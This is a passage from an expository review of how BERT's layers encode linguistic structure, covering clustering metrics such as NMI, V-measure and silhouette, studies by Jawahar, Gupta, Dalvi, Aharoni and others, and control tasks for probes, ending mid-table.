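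Jawahar and colleagues used k-means to sort the vectors from each layer into ten clusters. They compared the clusters with the chunk types using normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. The table shows their results beside the chunking scores of the linear probe that Liu and colleagues trained on each layer.

| Layer | NMI of clusters and chunk types | Chunking probe (out of 100) |
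|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.38** | 75.6 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 86.6 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 87.7 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 90.6 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 91.2 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 92.3 |
| 7 | 0.19 | **92.6** |
| 8 | 0.16 | 92.1 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 92.0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 91.3 |
| 11 | 0.16 | 90.7 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 89.4 |

NMI falls mostly between layers 3 and 6 and is nearly flat from layer 7 onwards. The probe's score rises over the same layers and peaks at layer 7, where NMI is half its starting value.

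### The t-SNE plots

Jawahar and colleagues also plotted the spans with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional vectors as points in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbouring vectors close together. In the plots for layers 1 and 2, chunks of the same type are grouped together. For example, "to demonstrate" is near other verb phrases. The types are less distinct in the plots for layers 11 and 12.

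The plots are weaker evidence than the scores. The code draws a plot for every layer, but the paper prints only these four and omits the layers where the score falls. t-SNE is also unreliable beyond close neighbours. The size of a group and its distance from other groups may not reflect the original vectors, and the picture can change with the settings and the random starting positions. The plots also colour each span by type without naming its words, so a tight group of prepositional chunks could just be many copies of "of".

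### How k-means forms clusters

K-means needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It then works as follows:

1. Choose k starting points, called centres, often by picking k of the vectors at random.
2. Assign every vector to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

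Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

The outer sum runs over the clusters, the inner sum runs over the vectors x in cluster j, and μⱼ is that cluster's centre. Steps 2 and 3 never increase the total, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop before reaching the lowest possible value.

An invented example shows how clustering works and how it can miss a linguistic category. Each of the example's four chunks has two numbers, the first reflecting the chunk's topic and the second its type.

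| Chunk | Topic | Type |
|---|---|---|
| the shares | 0 | 0 |
| to invest | 0 | 1 |
| the storm | 10 | 0 |
| to rain | 10 | 1 |

Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are "the shares" and "to rain". "To invest" has a squared distance of 1 from the first centre and 100 from the second, so it joins "the shares". "The storm" is closer to "to rain" and joins it. The centres move to (0, 0.5) and (10, 0.5), no chunk changes cluster, and the algorithm stops with a total of 1. The clusters match the topics perfectly but are unrelated to chunk type.

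If the starting centres are "the shares" and "to invest", the algorithm ends with the two noun phrases in one cluster and the two verb phrases in the other, for a total of 100. Programs usually try several starts and keep the result with the lowest total, so they would discard this one and return the clusters based on topic.

This happens because the vectors' total squared distance from their overall average is fixed, at 101 in this example. Any clustering splits this total into variation within clusters and variation between them. Reducing the variation within clusters therefore increases the variation between them, so the directions in which the vectors vary most tend to determine the clusters. A linear classifier can instead give the topic a weight of zero and identify all four chunk types correctly from the second number.

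### Deriving NMI from entropy

NMI measures how much the clusters reveal about the labels. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about an item's label in bits:

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of items with label c. If half the chunks are noun phrases and half are verb phrases, the entropy is 1 bit, the equivalent of one yes-or-no question per chunk.

Knowing a chunk's cluster may reduce this uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty, H(C|K), is the entropy of the labels inside each cluster, averaged over clusters in proportion to their size. The reduction is the mutual information:

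I(C; K) = H(C) − H(C|K)

Mutual information has no fixed maximum, so NMI divides it by an average of the entropies of the labels and the clusters:

NMI = I(C; K) / ½(H(C) + H(K))

Now suppose that there are 100 noun phrases and 100 verb phrases, and that k-means returns two clusters of 100. One contains 75 noun phrases and 25 verb phrases, and the other contains the reverse. The uncertainty left in each cluster is

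−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits

The mutual information is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. Both entropies are 1 bit, so NMI is also about 0.19, layer 12's score. If the clusters are 85% pure instead, the remaining uncertainty is 0.610 bits and NMI is 0.39, close to layer 1's score.

The example shows that NMI should not be read as a percentage, since a score of 0.19 can correspond to 75% accuracy. The real scores don't translate into 75% and 85% accuracy, however, because the experiment had ten clusters and chunk types of very different sizes.

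Other versions of NMI divide by the geometric mean of the two entropies, or by the larger or smaller one. Jawahar and colleagues don't specify which version they used. The choice doesn't affect the example, because both entropies are 1 bit, but it matters when the clusters and labels have different entropies.

### What other clustering scores reward

V-measure is usually the harmonic mean of two scores, homogeneity and completeness. This mean equals the version of NMI given above. Homogeneity, I(C; K) / H(C), is highest when each cluster contains only one type. Completeness, I(C; K) / H(K), is highest when all phrases of the same type are in one cluster.

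Many-to-one accuracy is the share of items whose type matches the most common type in their cluster. Several clusters can have the same most common type, so splitting a type across clusters does not lower the accuracy, which would be 100% if every item had its own cluster.

Adjusted scores correct for matches that arise by chance:

adjusted score = (score − expected score) / (maximum score − expected score)

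The expected score is the average for random clusters of the same sizes. The adjusted Rand index counts how often the clusters and the labels agree on whether two items belong together, then applies this correction. Random clusters score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

The next table compares these scores on a large invented sample in which half the chunks are noun phrases, a quarter are verb phrases and a quarter are prepositional phrases.

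| Clusters | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-measure | Many-to-one accuracy | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal clusters, each with one type (noun phrases split in two) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Noun phrases in one cluster, everything else in another | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Everything in one cluster | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

V-measure scores the four pure clusters higher than the two larger ones, while the adjusted Rand index scores them lower. Many-to-one accuracy is 50% for a clustering that contains no information.

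The silhouette needs no labels. For each item, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average silhouette over all items is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and negative when many items are closer to another cluster than to their own. In the example with shares and storms, grouping by topic scores 0.90 and grouping by chunk type scores −0.45. A high silhouette therefore shows that the clusters are well separated, but not what the items in each cluster have in common.

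### Why the clustering score falls while the probe's rises

The contrast comes partly from differences between the tasks. Jawahar and colleagues gave the algorithm complete chunks, while Liu and colleagues' probe receives one word's vector at a time and has to determine where chunks begin as well as their type. At layer 1 the probe scores 75.6, slightly below the 77.1 of a baseline used by Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz, which gives each word the most common chunk tag for its part of speech. Some of the probe's improvement at later layers may therefore come from finding boundaries, which the clustering experiment did not test.

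But boundaries cannot explain the whole contrast. In another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the probe predicts only the type of constituent directly above a word in the syntax tree. Its score still rises from 89.5 at layer 1 to 95.7 at layer 7, and it is 94.6 at layer 12. A trained classifier can extract phrase type more easily from the upper layers than from layer 1, even though the upper layers' clusters match phrase type less well.

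K-means could match many of the chunk types at layer 1 by grouping chunks that share a word, without any analysis of syntax. At this layer, a token's vector still depends mostly on the word itself, and a chunk's first word often indicates its type. "Of" marks a prepositional phrase, "the" a noun phrase, and "to" in "to demonstrate" a verb phrase. "To" can also be a prepositional chunk by itself, as in "to the cabinet", but then it is also the chunk's last word, so the span vector is different.

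In higher layers, the vector for "of" also reflects the surrounding words, so the vectors for different occurrences of "of" are farther apart. The chunk type may still be encoded, perhaps more reliably, but it accounts for less of the total variation. A trained probe would then find it easily, while k-means could easily miss it, as in the four-chunk example.

Prepositions alone could account for much of the score at layer 1. They make up 20% of the chunks in the CoNLL-2000 training data and involve few distinct words. If two of ten equal-sized clusters contained all the prepositional chunks and nothing else, and the other eight were random mixtures of the remaining chunks, NMI would be about 0.28, even though the clusters would not distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases.

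### Which parts of the explanation have been tested

Several studies support the claim that clusters in the lower layers reflect the words themselves. *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021) clustered occurrences of the same word in English and German. At layer 1, the clusters closely matched the word's written form, with an adjusted Rand index of about 0.9. The written form still had some influence at layer 12, where the index was about 0.4.

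*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) measured how easily a linear classifier could separate groups of BERT's vectors, using 80 frequent words with 50 occurrences of each. The words were easiest to separate at layer 0 and became much harder to separate in later layers. Parts of speech also became harder to separate, but less so. This measure does not use k-means, so the loss of word-based groups in the upper layers does not depend on that algorithm.

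Whole phrases also tend to group by shared words. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) compared the similarity of phrase vectors with people's ratings of how similar the phrases' meanings were. The vectors of BERT and four related models matched the ratings well on 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases, but the correlation often fell to about zero on 410 pairs that contained the same two words in reverse order, such as "law school" and "school law". A topic model in *Phrase-BERT* (2021) put "his album", "the album" and "an album" together when it used BERT's phrase vectors. These phrases share their last word, so first words are not the only ones that affect the grouping.

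Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing the first-word explanation in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They sorted about 210,000 words of news text into 1,000 clusters at each layer of BERT-base, leaving out function words such as "of" and "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. Without these words, the pattern reversed, and fewer clusters matched a chunk tag in the lower layers than in the middle and higher layers. Many of the clusters at layer 0 grouped words that shared a string of letters.

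This is what the explanation predicts, but the study differs from Jawahar and colleagues' experiment in other ways too. Dalvi and colleagues clustered single words instead of phrases, used a hundred times as many clusters, and counted a match only when at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. The chunk tags also came from a classifier built on BERT, and this could favour the layers that such a classifier relies on most.

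Results on word meaning also suggest that upper layers can form useful clusters when the uses being compared are all of the same word. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) used the silhouette score to estimate how cleanly a word's uses divide into separate senses. The estimates had a correlation of up to 0.69 with a measure based on human judgements, and the correlation rose with each layer up to layer 10.

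Two parts of the explanation remain inferences. Jawahar and colleagues did not report which words ended up in each cluster, so their results cannot show how much of the score at layer 1 comes from first words. They also did not measure how much of the variation at each layer relates to chunk type. Hewitt and Manning found that a small share of BERT's dimensions is enough to recover sentence trees. This fits the idea that syntax occupies weak directions, but it concerns dependencies between words, not chunk types. In *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax*, Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2020) compressed BERT's vectors with a trained network before clustering constituents, and got the best match at layer 4 instead of layer 1.

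The upper layers' vectors also tend to point in similar directions, and the training task shapes what those vectors contain. Both are possible causes of lower scores (see the section on the last layers).

### How far the scores can be trusted

The most important omission is a baseline. Jawahar and colleagues tested an untrained BERT in their sentence-level experiments, but they report clustering results for neither an untrained BERT nor layer 0. Even an untrained network's lower layers keep much of each word's identity. If layer 0 or an untrained layer 1 also scored about 0.38, the result would show that the input words reveal chunk type without any contribution from BERT's training. Liu and colleagues' probe scores 69.9 at layer 0, so the words alone reveal a good deal about chunk type.

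The unequal sizes of the chunk types also affect the scores. Noun phrases make up 51% of the training data, verb phrases and prepositional phrases 20% each, and the other eight types about 9% together. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 1,545 noun phrases but only 58 adjective phrases and 16 verb particles (such as "up" in "give up"). The rare types have little influence on NMI, which mostly reflects how well the clusters separate the three common types.

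With ten clusters, k-means is likely to split the noun phrases into several groups, which lowers NMI even if every group is pure. The entropy of the chunk types in the training data is 1.88 bits, while that of ten equal clusters is 3.32 bits, so NMI for such clusters could not exceed 2 × 1.88 / (1.88 + 3.32) = 0.72. Part of the fall in NMI across layers could come from changes in how k-means divides the noun phrases, but checking this would require scores for each chunk type.

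The choice of k = 10 is also somewhat arbitrary. Jawahar and colleagues give ten as the number of chunk types, but the training data contains eleven, and the t-SNE plots show only eight, plus a label for spans that aren't chunks. It is unclear whether those 500 spans count as a separate class in the scores. A layer where each type forms many small groups would do badly with ten clusters but might do well with a hundred. Results for several values of k would show whether the lower layers match chunk types better in general or only when there are ten clusters.

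The lack of a correction for chance matters much less. With about 3,500 spans and ten clusters, random assignment would give an NMI of less than 0.01, far below the lowest score in the table.

Random variation is a bigger concern. The result depends on which spans the researchers sampled and where k-means started, but Jawahar and colleagues give one score per layer and no measure of spread. Gupta and colleagues repeated their own clustering five times, and at one layer the V-measure had a spread of ±5.5 points out of 100. Their method involves training a network, so it may vary more than plain k-means. Still, Jawahar and colleagues' scores for layers 6 to 12 all lie within 0.04 of one another, which is too close to rank those layers or to treat the small rise at layer 12 as real. The drop from 0.38 to below 0.20 is much larger and fairly steady, and they mention similar results from preliminary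 experiments with BERT-large.

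## Clustering words, constructions and sentences

Jawahar and colleagues' clusters matched chunk types best at layer 1. Other researchers have clustered single words, different uses of one word and whole sentences, and compared the clusters with parts of speech, meanings and topics. The best-matching layer ranges from layer 0 to layer 12, depending on the comparison.

### Compressing the vectors before clustering

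K-means often misses a property that accounts for little of the variation in BERT's vectors. Gupta and colleagues tried to overcome this with SyntDEC, a method that compresses the vectors and clusters them together:

1. An autoencoder, a network that shrinks its input and then tries to rebuild it, learns to reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 75.
2. K-means clusters the short vectors to find starting centres.
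3. The program gives each word a share in every cluster, with larger shares for nearer centres.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder and the centres to make the shares more decisive, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

The share of word i in cluster j depends on the distance between the word's short vector zᵢ and the centre μⱼ:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖zᵢ − μⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ (1 + ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²)⁻¹

Suppose there are two clusters, and a word's squared distances from their centres are 1 and 3. The two terms are 1/(1+1) = 1/2 and 1/(1+3) = 1/4, so the shares are 0.67 and 0.33. SyntDEC squares each share, divides it by the cluster's size and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the clusters are equally large, this gives target shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and training pulls the word towards the first centre. Training also penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing the original vectors badly, because otherwise all the words tend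 to fall into one cluster.

Gupta and colleagues tested SyntDEC on newspaper text labelled with 45 part-of-speech tags. They averaged each word's vectors across all layers and grouped the results into 45 clusters. Many-to-one accuracy rose from 69.1% with k-means to 74.4% with SyntDEC for English BERT, and from 72.4% to 77.8% for multilingual BERT. Much of the gain came from compression alone, which gave 73.8% for English BERT and 75.3% for multilingual BERT. English BERT did best with a version that rebuilds each word's vector from those of its neighbours.

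The clusters don't depend only on the forms of particular words. In a test with 12 tags and ten languages, clusters learned from English alone scored 73.9% on average, compared with 75.7% for clusters learned separately in each language. Even on Japanese, the English clusters scored 80.3%, only about four points below the Japanese ones.

SyntDEC trains without labels, but labels still had some influence, since Gupta and colleagues set the number of clusters to the number of tags and chose the method's settings on the English data. A high score also does not require BERT's vectors, as a specialised system built on older word vectors reached 80.8% on the same 45 tags.

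### Why the expected layer and the best layer differ

Gupta and colleagues also ran SyntDEC on one layer at a time. The table gives many-to-one accuracy for the 45 tags and V-measure, multiplied by 100, for types of phrase, which here are constituents rather than chunks.

| Layer | Part of speech, English BERT | Part of speech, multilingual BERT | Phrase type, English BERT | Phrase type, multilingual BERT |
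|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5 | 66.9 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 67.9 | 72.6 | 39.7 | 39.1 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 76.2 | **44.0** | 43.0 |
| 5 | 72.6 | **79.2** | 39.3 | 44.1 |
| 6 | **73.9** | 77.5 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 9 | 73.0 | 73.9 | 34.9 | 46.2 |
| 10 | 65.7 | 73.2 | 16.4 | **46.3** |
| 11 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 14.9 | 45.1 |
| 12 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 22.3 | 43.3 |

For English BERT, part-of-speech clusters at layer 11 are hardly better than at layer 0. The performance of supervised probes falls much less in the upper layers. Liu and colleagues' linear probe for part of speech lost only about one point between layers 6 and 12.

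Yet SyntDEC has a higher expected layer than a supervised probe for both tasks and both models. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that clustering benefits more from higher layers. Applying the expected-layer formula to their part-of-speech scores gives about 4.0 for English BERT and 5.4 for multilingual BERT.

The two results are compatible because the expected layer measures where improvements occur. A supervised probe for part of speech improves noticeably at layer 1 and has little left to gain after that, so its expected layer is low. SyntDEC improves more gradually. For English BERT, its score rises from 61.6% with layer 0 alone to 72.8% with layers 0 to 7, then stays within a point of 72.8% as higher layers are added. Because SyntDEC averages the vectors of all its input layers, a poor upper layer has only a small effect on the score. A higher expected layer therefore doesn't mean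 the upper layers form good clusters on their own.

On phrases, English BERT does best at layer 4 and falls sharply after layer 9, whereas multilingual BERT does best at layer 10 and barely declines. Both models have twelve layers and learned by predicting hidden words, so neither depth nor the training task can fully explain English BERT's drop.

How the researchers built the phrase vector mattered even more than which layer they used. With multilingual BERT, SyntDEC labelled 79.6% of phrases correctly when they joined the vectors of the first and last words, but only 49.8% when they averaged the vectors of all the words. Gupta and colleagues suggest that averaging loses word order. The first and last words may also reveal the type of phrase on their own, as they probably do in Jawahar and colleagues' experiment.

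### Spelling, grammar and meaning

Dalvi and colleagues compared the same clusters with many kinds of label, so their study is the most direct test of how the best layer depends on the target. Their hierarchical clustering starts with each word as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters, until 1,000 remain.

Three people examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from layer 12 and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, as in "9.6%", and a closely related one contained decimal numbers used for money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". Other clusters contained places in Germany or adjectives ending in -est.

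The annotators needed 174 labels: 152 for meaning, 11 for spelling or other surface features, 10 for word forms and one for syntax. These counts of labels do not show that most of the clusters are semantic, because meaning can be divided much more finely than grammar.

Labelling every layer by hand would have cost too much, so Dalvi and colleagues compared the layers automatically, again requiring 90% of a cluster's words to fit a category. Different categories peaked at different depths:

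| Category | Where the most clusters match | Matching clusters at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared string of letters | Layer 0, then a steady decline | 20 |
| Shared suffix | Lower-middle layers | 5 |
| Part of speech | Middle and higher layers | 297 |
| Chunk tag | Middle and higher layers | 63 |
| Semantic tag | Middle and higher layers | 96 |
| Meaning group in WordNet, a dictionary database | Layer 0, with a steady drop after the middle layers | 39 |
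| Capitalisation | Higher layers | 229 |
| First word of a sentence | Last layers | 35 |

Dalvi and colleagues conclude that lower layers learn shallow features of words, while higher layers learn semantic relations. But some clusters in the lower layers already match WordNet categories, such as words for family members. WordNet lists the meanings a word can have, so a vector for the word alone may be enough to match its categories. Semantic tags depend more on how a sentence uses the word, and they match more clusters in the middle and higher layers. Whether BERT appears to encode meaning in its lower or higher layers can therefore depend on which semantic labels are used.

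Capitalisation and sentence position match the most clusters near the top layers, although they are surface features, which the pipeline view would place near the bottom. Capitalisation may remain prominent because capital letters help to identify names. The first-word result is more surprising, because layer 0 contains explicit position information but has no clusters based on it.

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) studied seven models in a follow-up paper, *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, and again found that features such as affixes dominated the lower layers, while morphological and syntactic relations were clearer in the middle and higher layers.

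### Senses of the same word

Differences in context become more visible when all the vectors belong to the same word, because the clusters cannot separate different words. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, plotted 1,000 uses of one word at a time with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, draws vectors in two dimensions. The uses of "die" formed clear groups for three meanings. Within one group, the points were arranged roughly by how many people died.

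To measure this, the researchers averaged the BERT-base vectors for each labelled sense and gave each test word the sense with the nearest average. Like k-means, this method assigns each item to the nearest centre, but it uses labels to find the centres, so it is a simple classifier rather than a clustering method. It scored 71.1 out of 100, and its accuracy rose with every layer. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scored 64.8, so most of the score can be reached without using the vectors to distinguish senses.

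Coenen and colleagues then trained a matrix, similar to Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, to bring uses of the same sense closer together. It raised the last layer's score only to 71.5 but helped the earlier layers much more. Some of the steady rise across layers therefore occurs because senses become easier to distinguish by distance, rather than because the layers contain more information about them.

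Another experiment showed that a word's vector can pick up meaning from unrelated text nearby. The researchers took pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined them with "and". At the last layer, the word's vector was closer to the average vector for the wrong sense in 8.23% of cases, compared with 2.43% when the sentences were separate. Joining a random sentence instead did not cause a similar increase.

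Other evidence on senses is mixed. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports that BERT's vectors for the same sense become less similar in later layers, and that uses of the same sense are on average hardly more similar than uses of different senses. The earlier result could still hold, because a word's vectors can move apart as their contexts differ and still remain slightly closer to others of the same sense. Averaging many uses makes such small differences easier to detect.

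*Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) used linear probes and found the most information about word senses in BERT's middle and upper layers, but only on one of three datasets. The probes performed poorly on another dataset, and their accuracy was similar throughout the network on the third. The pattern also varies between models. In *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) found that DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, identified senses best at layers 7 and 8. Its last layer was about 15 percentage points less accurate.

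Uses of one word can also group by grammar. In an example from *LayerFlow* (2025), the middle layers separate "active" before a noun ("active volcano") from "active" after a verb ("the volcano is still active"). The meaning hardly changes, so comparing the groups with word senses would not reveal this division.

### Sentences from different sources

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, clustered sentences by domain, the kind of text each came from. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film and television subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and computer manuals. For each sentence, they averaged the token vectors from the last layer.

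They clustered these averages with a Gaussian mixture model, which gives each item a probability of belonging to each cluster, whereas k-means assigns it to exactly one. Each cluster also has its own shape and spread, so an item's most likely cluster isn't always the one with the nearest centre. They scored the clusters by purity, also called many-to-one accuracy.

With five clusters, BERT-base scored 87.7%, compared with 53.7% for averages of older word vectors (word2vec) that ignore context. Before clustering, the researchers reduced the vectors to the directions in which they varied most. Without this step, BERT-base scored only slightly lower, at 85.7%, but BERT-large fell from 85.6% to 68.6%.

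With fifteen clusters, word2vec reached 73.4% purity and BERT-base 88.4%. High purity is easier to reach with more clusters, but the smaller gap also shows that vocabulary alone reveals much about a sentence's source. Aharoni and Goldberg report 15.1% for random assignment to five clusters. That figure must be a mistake or a different measure, because purity cannot fall below 20% when five domains are equally large.

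Many of BERT's errors were understandable. The subtitle "Oxygen supply at 50%" ended up among medical texts, and "I am Spa'am, high priest of the boars" among the Koran sentences. The misplaced sentences were short, averaging 11.6 tokens against 20.5 overall. Some of these errors arguably come from the labels, since a sentence's source does not always match its topic.

The last layer is therefore not generally bad for clustering, even though its clusters match chunk types and parts of speech poorly. A topic affects many words in a sentence, and averaging their vectors probably strengthens what they share. But Aharoni and Goldberg tested only the last layer, and they note that other layers might do better.

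### Sentence patterns with their own meaning

Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, studied patterns that link a verb to the other parts of a sentence and contribute a meaning of their own. For example, "fight" does not normally describe travel, but "He fought his way to the top" does. The researchers collected 200 sentences from fiction for each of four constructions:

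| Construction | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resultative | An action changes something's state | She painted the wall red |
| Caused-motion | An action moves something | He pushed the cart into the garage |
| Ditransitive | Someone gives something to someone | She gave him a book |
| *Way* construction | Someone makes progress through an action | He fought his way to the top |

Linear probes were trained on BERT-base to identify a sentence's construction from the vector of the [CLS] token, subject, verb, object or determiner. At layer 1, all the probes scored close to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. From layer 2 to layer 12, they all scored above 90%.

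Liu and Wu also measured how well the [CLS] vectors separate by construction at each layer, using the generalized discrimination value (GDV). The GDV is the average distance between sentences with the same construction minus the average distance between sentences with different constructions, adjusted for the number of dimensions. Zero means no separation, and more negative values mean better separation. The GDV was lowest at layer 4, at about −0.072, then rose slightly and levelled off.

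Two-dimensional plots of the same vectors showed a similar pattern. The constructions overlapped at layers 1 and 2 and were most distinct at layers 4 and 5. A probe could therefore distinguish them at layer 2, before they formed visible groups.

The jump from 25% to over 90% is weak evidence that BERT starts recognising constructions at layer 2. In the *way* construction, the object is always the word "way", and a token's vector at layer 1 still mostly reflects the word itself. A probe on the object should therefore easily identify these sentences, which make up a quarter of the total. Even if it guessed among the other three constructions, it would be right about half the time overall. The near-chance score suggests a problem with the measurement at layer 1.

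The high scores above layer 1 have a similar weakness. Liu and Wu found their sentences by searching for patterns such as a verb followed by a possessive and "way", or a verb followed by a pronoun and a noun. A probe could recognise many of these from particular words or parts of speech, without any representation of the construction's meaning. Running the probes on an untrained BERT would show how much these clues contribute.

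*Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) describes a stricter experiment by Li and colleagues (2022), who clustered sentences to test whether they grouped by verb or by construction. Sentences with the same construction shared no words. Models trained on more text grouped the sentences by construction more often, much as more proficient speakers of English do. However, the study used RoBERTa and smaller versions of it, not BERT.

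### Vector lengths and function words

Most of the measures above depend on distances or angles between vectors. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) looked for a relationship between the directions of vectors and their lengths. They ran 100 paragraphs through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B.

For each token u, they computed how closely every other token v in the passage points in the same direction, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They then fitted a straight line that predicts each vector's length from this cosine:

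‖v‖ ≈ a + b · cos(u, v)

If the line fits well, u is a "magnet", and its strength is R², the share of the variation in length that the line explains. The magnet is repelling if b is negative, which means that tokens pointing in the same direction as u tend to be short, and attracting if b is positive, which means that they tend to be long. The names are metaphors, since the measure doesn't show that u causes the other vectors to be short or long.

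In the early layers of all five models, repelling magnets tended to be function words such as "the" and "was", while nouns, verbs and other content words tended not to be. The correlation between magnet strength and type of word reached 0.8 and declined in deeper layers. The researchers see this as evidence for the pipeline view that avoids the problems of trained probes. But function words are also the most common words in English, so the pattern could reflect frequency rather than syntax.

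They also removed magnets from versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned to tag parts of speech or to judge whether a text is positive or negative. They replaced strong repelling magnets with zeros at layers 1 to 3, and strong attracting magnets with zeros at layers 10 to 12. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in percent, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random tokens.

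| Layer | Tagging, random tokens | Tagging, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

Removing early magnets damages tagging most, and removing late ones damages sentiment most, as the researchers expected if BERT handles syntax before semantics. However, early magnets matter for sentiment too, since removing them at layer 1 leaves accuracy at 61.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

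A tagging accuracy of 6.8% also seems too low to result from losing syntax alone, since tagging every word as a noun would probably do better. Zeroing so many important vectors may push the rest of the network into a state that never occurred in training. The late-layer results may also have a simpler explanation. By layer 10, each word's vector may already contain the information needed for tagging, while sentiment classification still requires combining information from across the text.

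The reported accuracies before removal may have been swapped. They are 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, yet tagging accuracy is 94.9% after the removals at layers 10 and 11.

All the removal tests used fine-tuned versions of BERT, so they don't show what the magnets do in the original model or the other four. The correlation with function words is the only evidence for the pipeline view that covers all five models, and it is limited to English.

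### Best layer for each target

The table lists the main results for BERT. The scores in different rows are not comparable, because the studies used different measures and numbers of clusters. Dalvi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the best layer depends on the target, since they kept the clusters the same and changed only the labels.

| Target | Unit | Method | Score | Best layer |
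|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk type (Jawahar and colleagues) | Phrase | K-means, 10 clusters | NMI 0.38 | 1 |
| Part of speech (Gupta and colleagues) | Word | SyntDEC, 45 clusters | 73.9% many-to-one accuracy | 6 (multilingual BERT: 5, with 79.2%) |
| Phrase type (Gupta and colleagues) | Phrase | SyntDEC | V-measure 0.44 | 4 (multilingual BERT: 10, with 0.46) |
| Shared letters (Dalvi and colleagues) | Word | Hierarchical, 1,000 clusters | 20 clusters match at layer 12 | 0 |
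| Part of speech (Dalvi and colleagues) | Word | Hierarchical, 1,000 clusters | 297 clusters match at layer 12 | Middle and higher |
| WordNet group (Dalvi and colleagues) | Word | Hierarchical, 1,000 clusters | 39 clusters match at layer 12 | 0 |
| Word sense (Coenen and colleagues) | One use of a word | Nearest average of a labelled sense | 71.1 out of 100 | 12 |
| Text domain (Aharoni and Goldberg) | Sentence | Gaussian mixture, 5 clusters | 87.7% purity | Only 12 tested |
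| Construction (Liu and Wu) | Sentence | Separation of labelled groups | GDV −0.072 | 4 |

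## Control experiments and interventions

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as on BERT. If a probe labels 97% of words with the right part of speech, BERT's vectors may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have memorised which words are usually nouns. Control experiments change the probe's task or data to see how much of the score could come from the probe alone. Interventions test whether BERT uses the information the probe finds, by changing BERT's vectors and checking whether its predictions get worse.

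### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with no linguistic content. For part of speech, this control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, and the word keeps its tag wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be a preposition. No language model can have learned these labels, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise the label. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

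selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, an earlier LSTM-based model, rather than BERT. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but more than 21 on the random one, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo.

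Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy on the real tags at 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it made almost no difference.

### How the correction can change the best layer

The next table gives the linear probe's results, in percent, for both of ELMo's context layers and for an untrained LSTM that receives ELMo's layer 0 as input.

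| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
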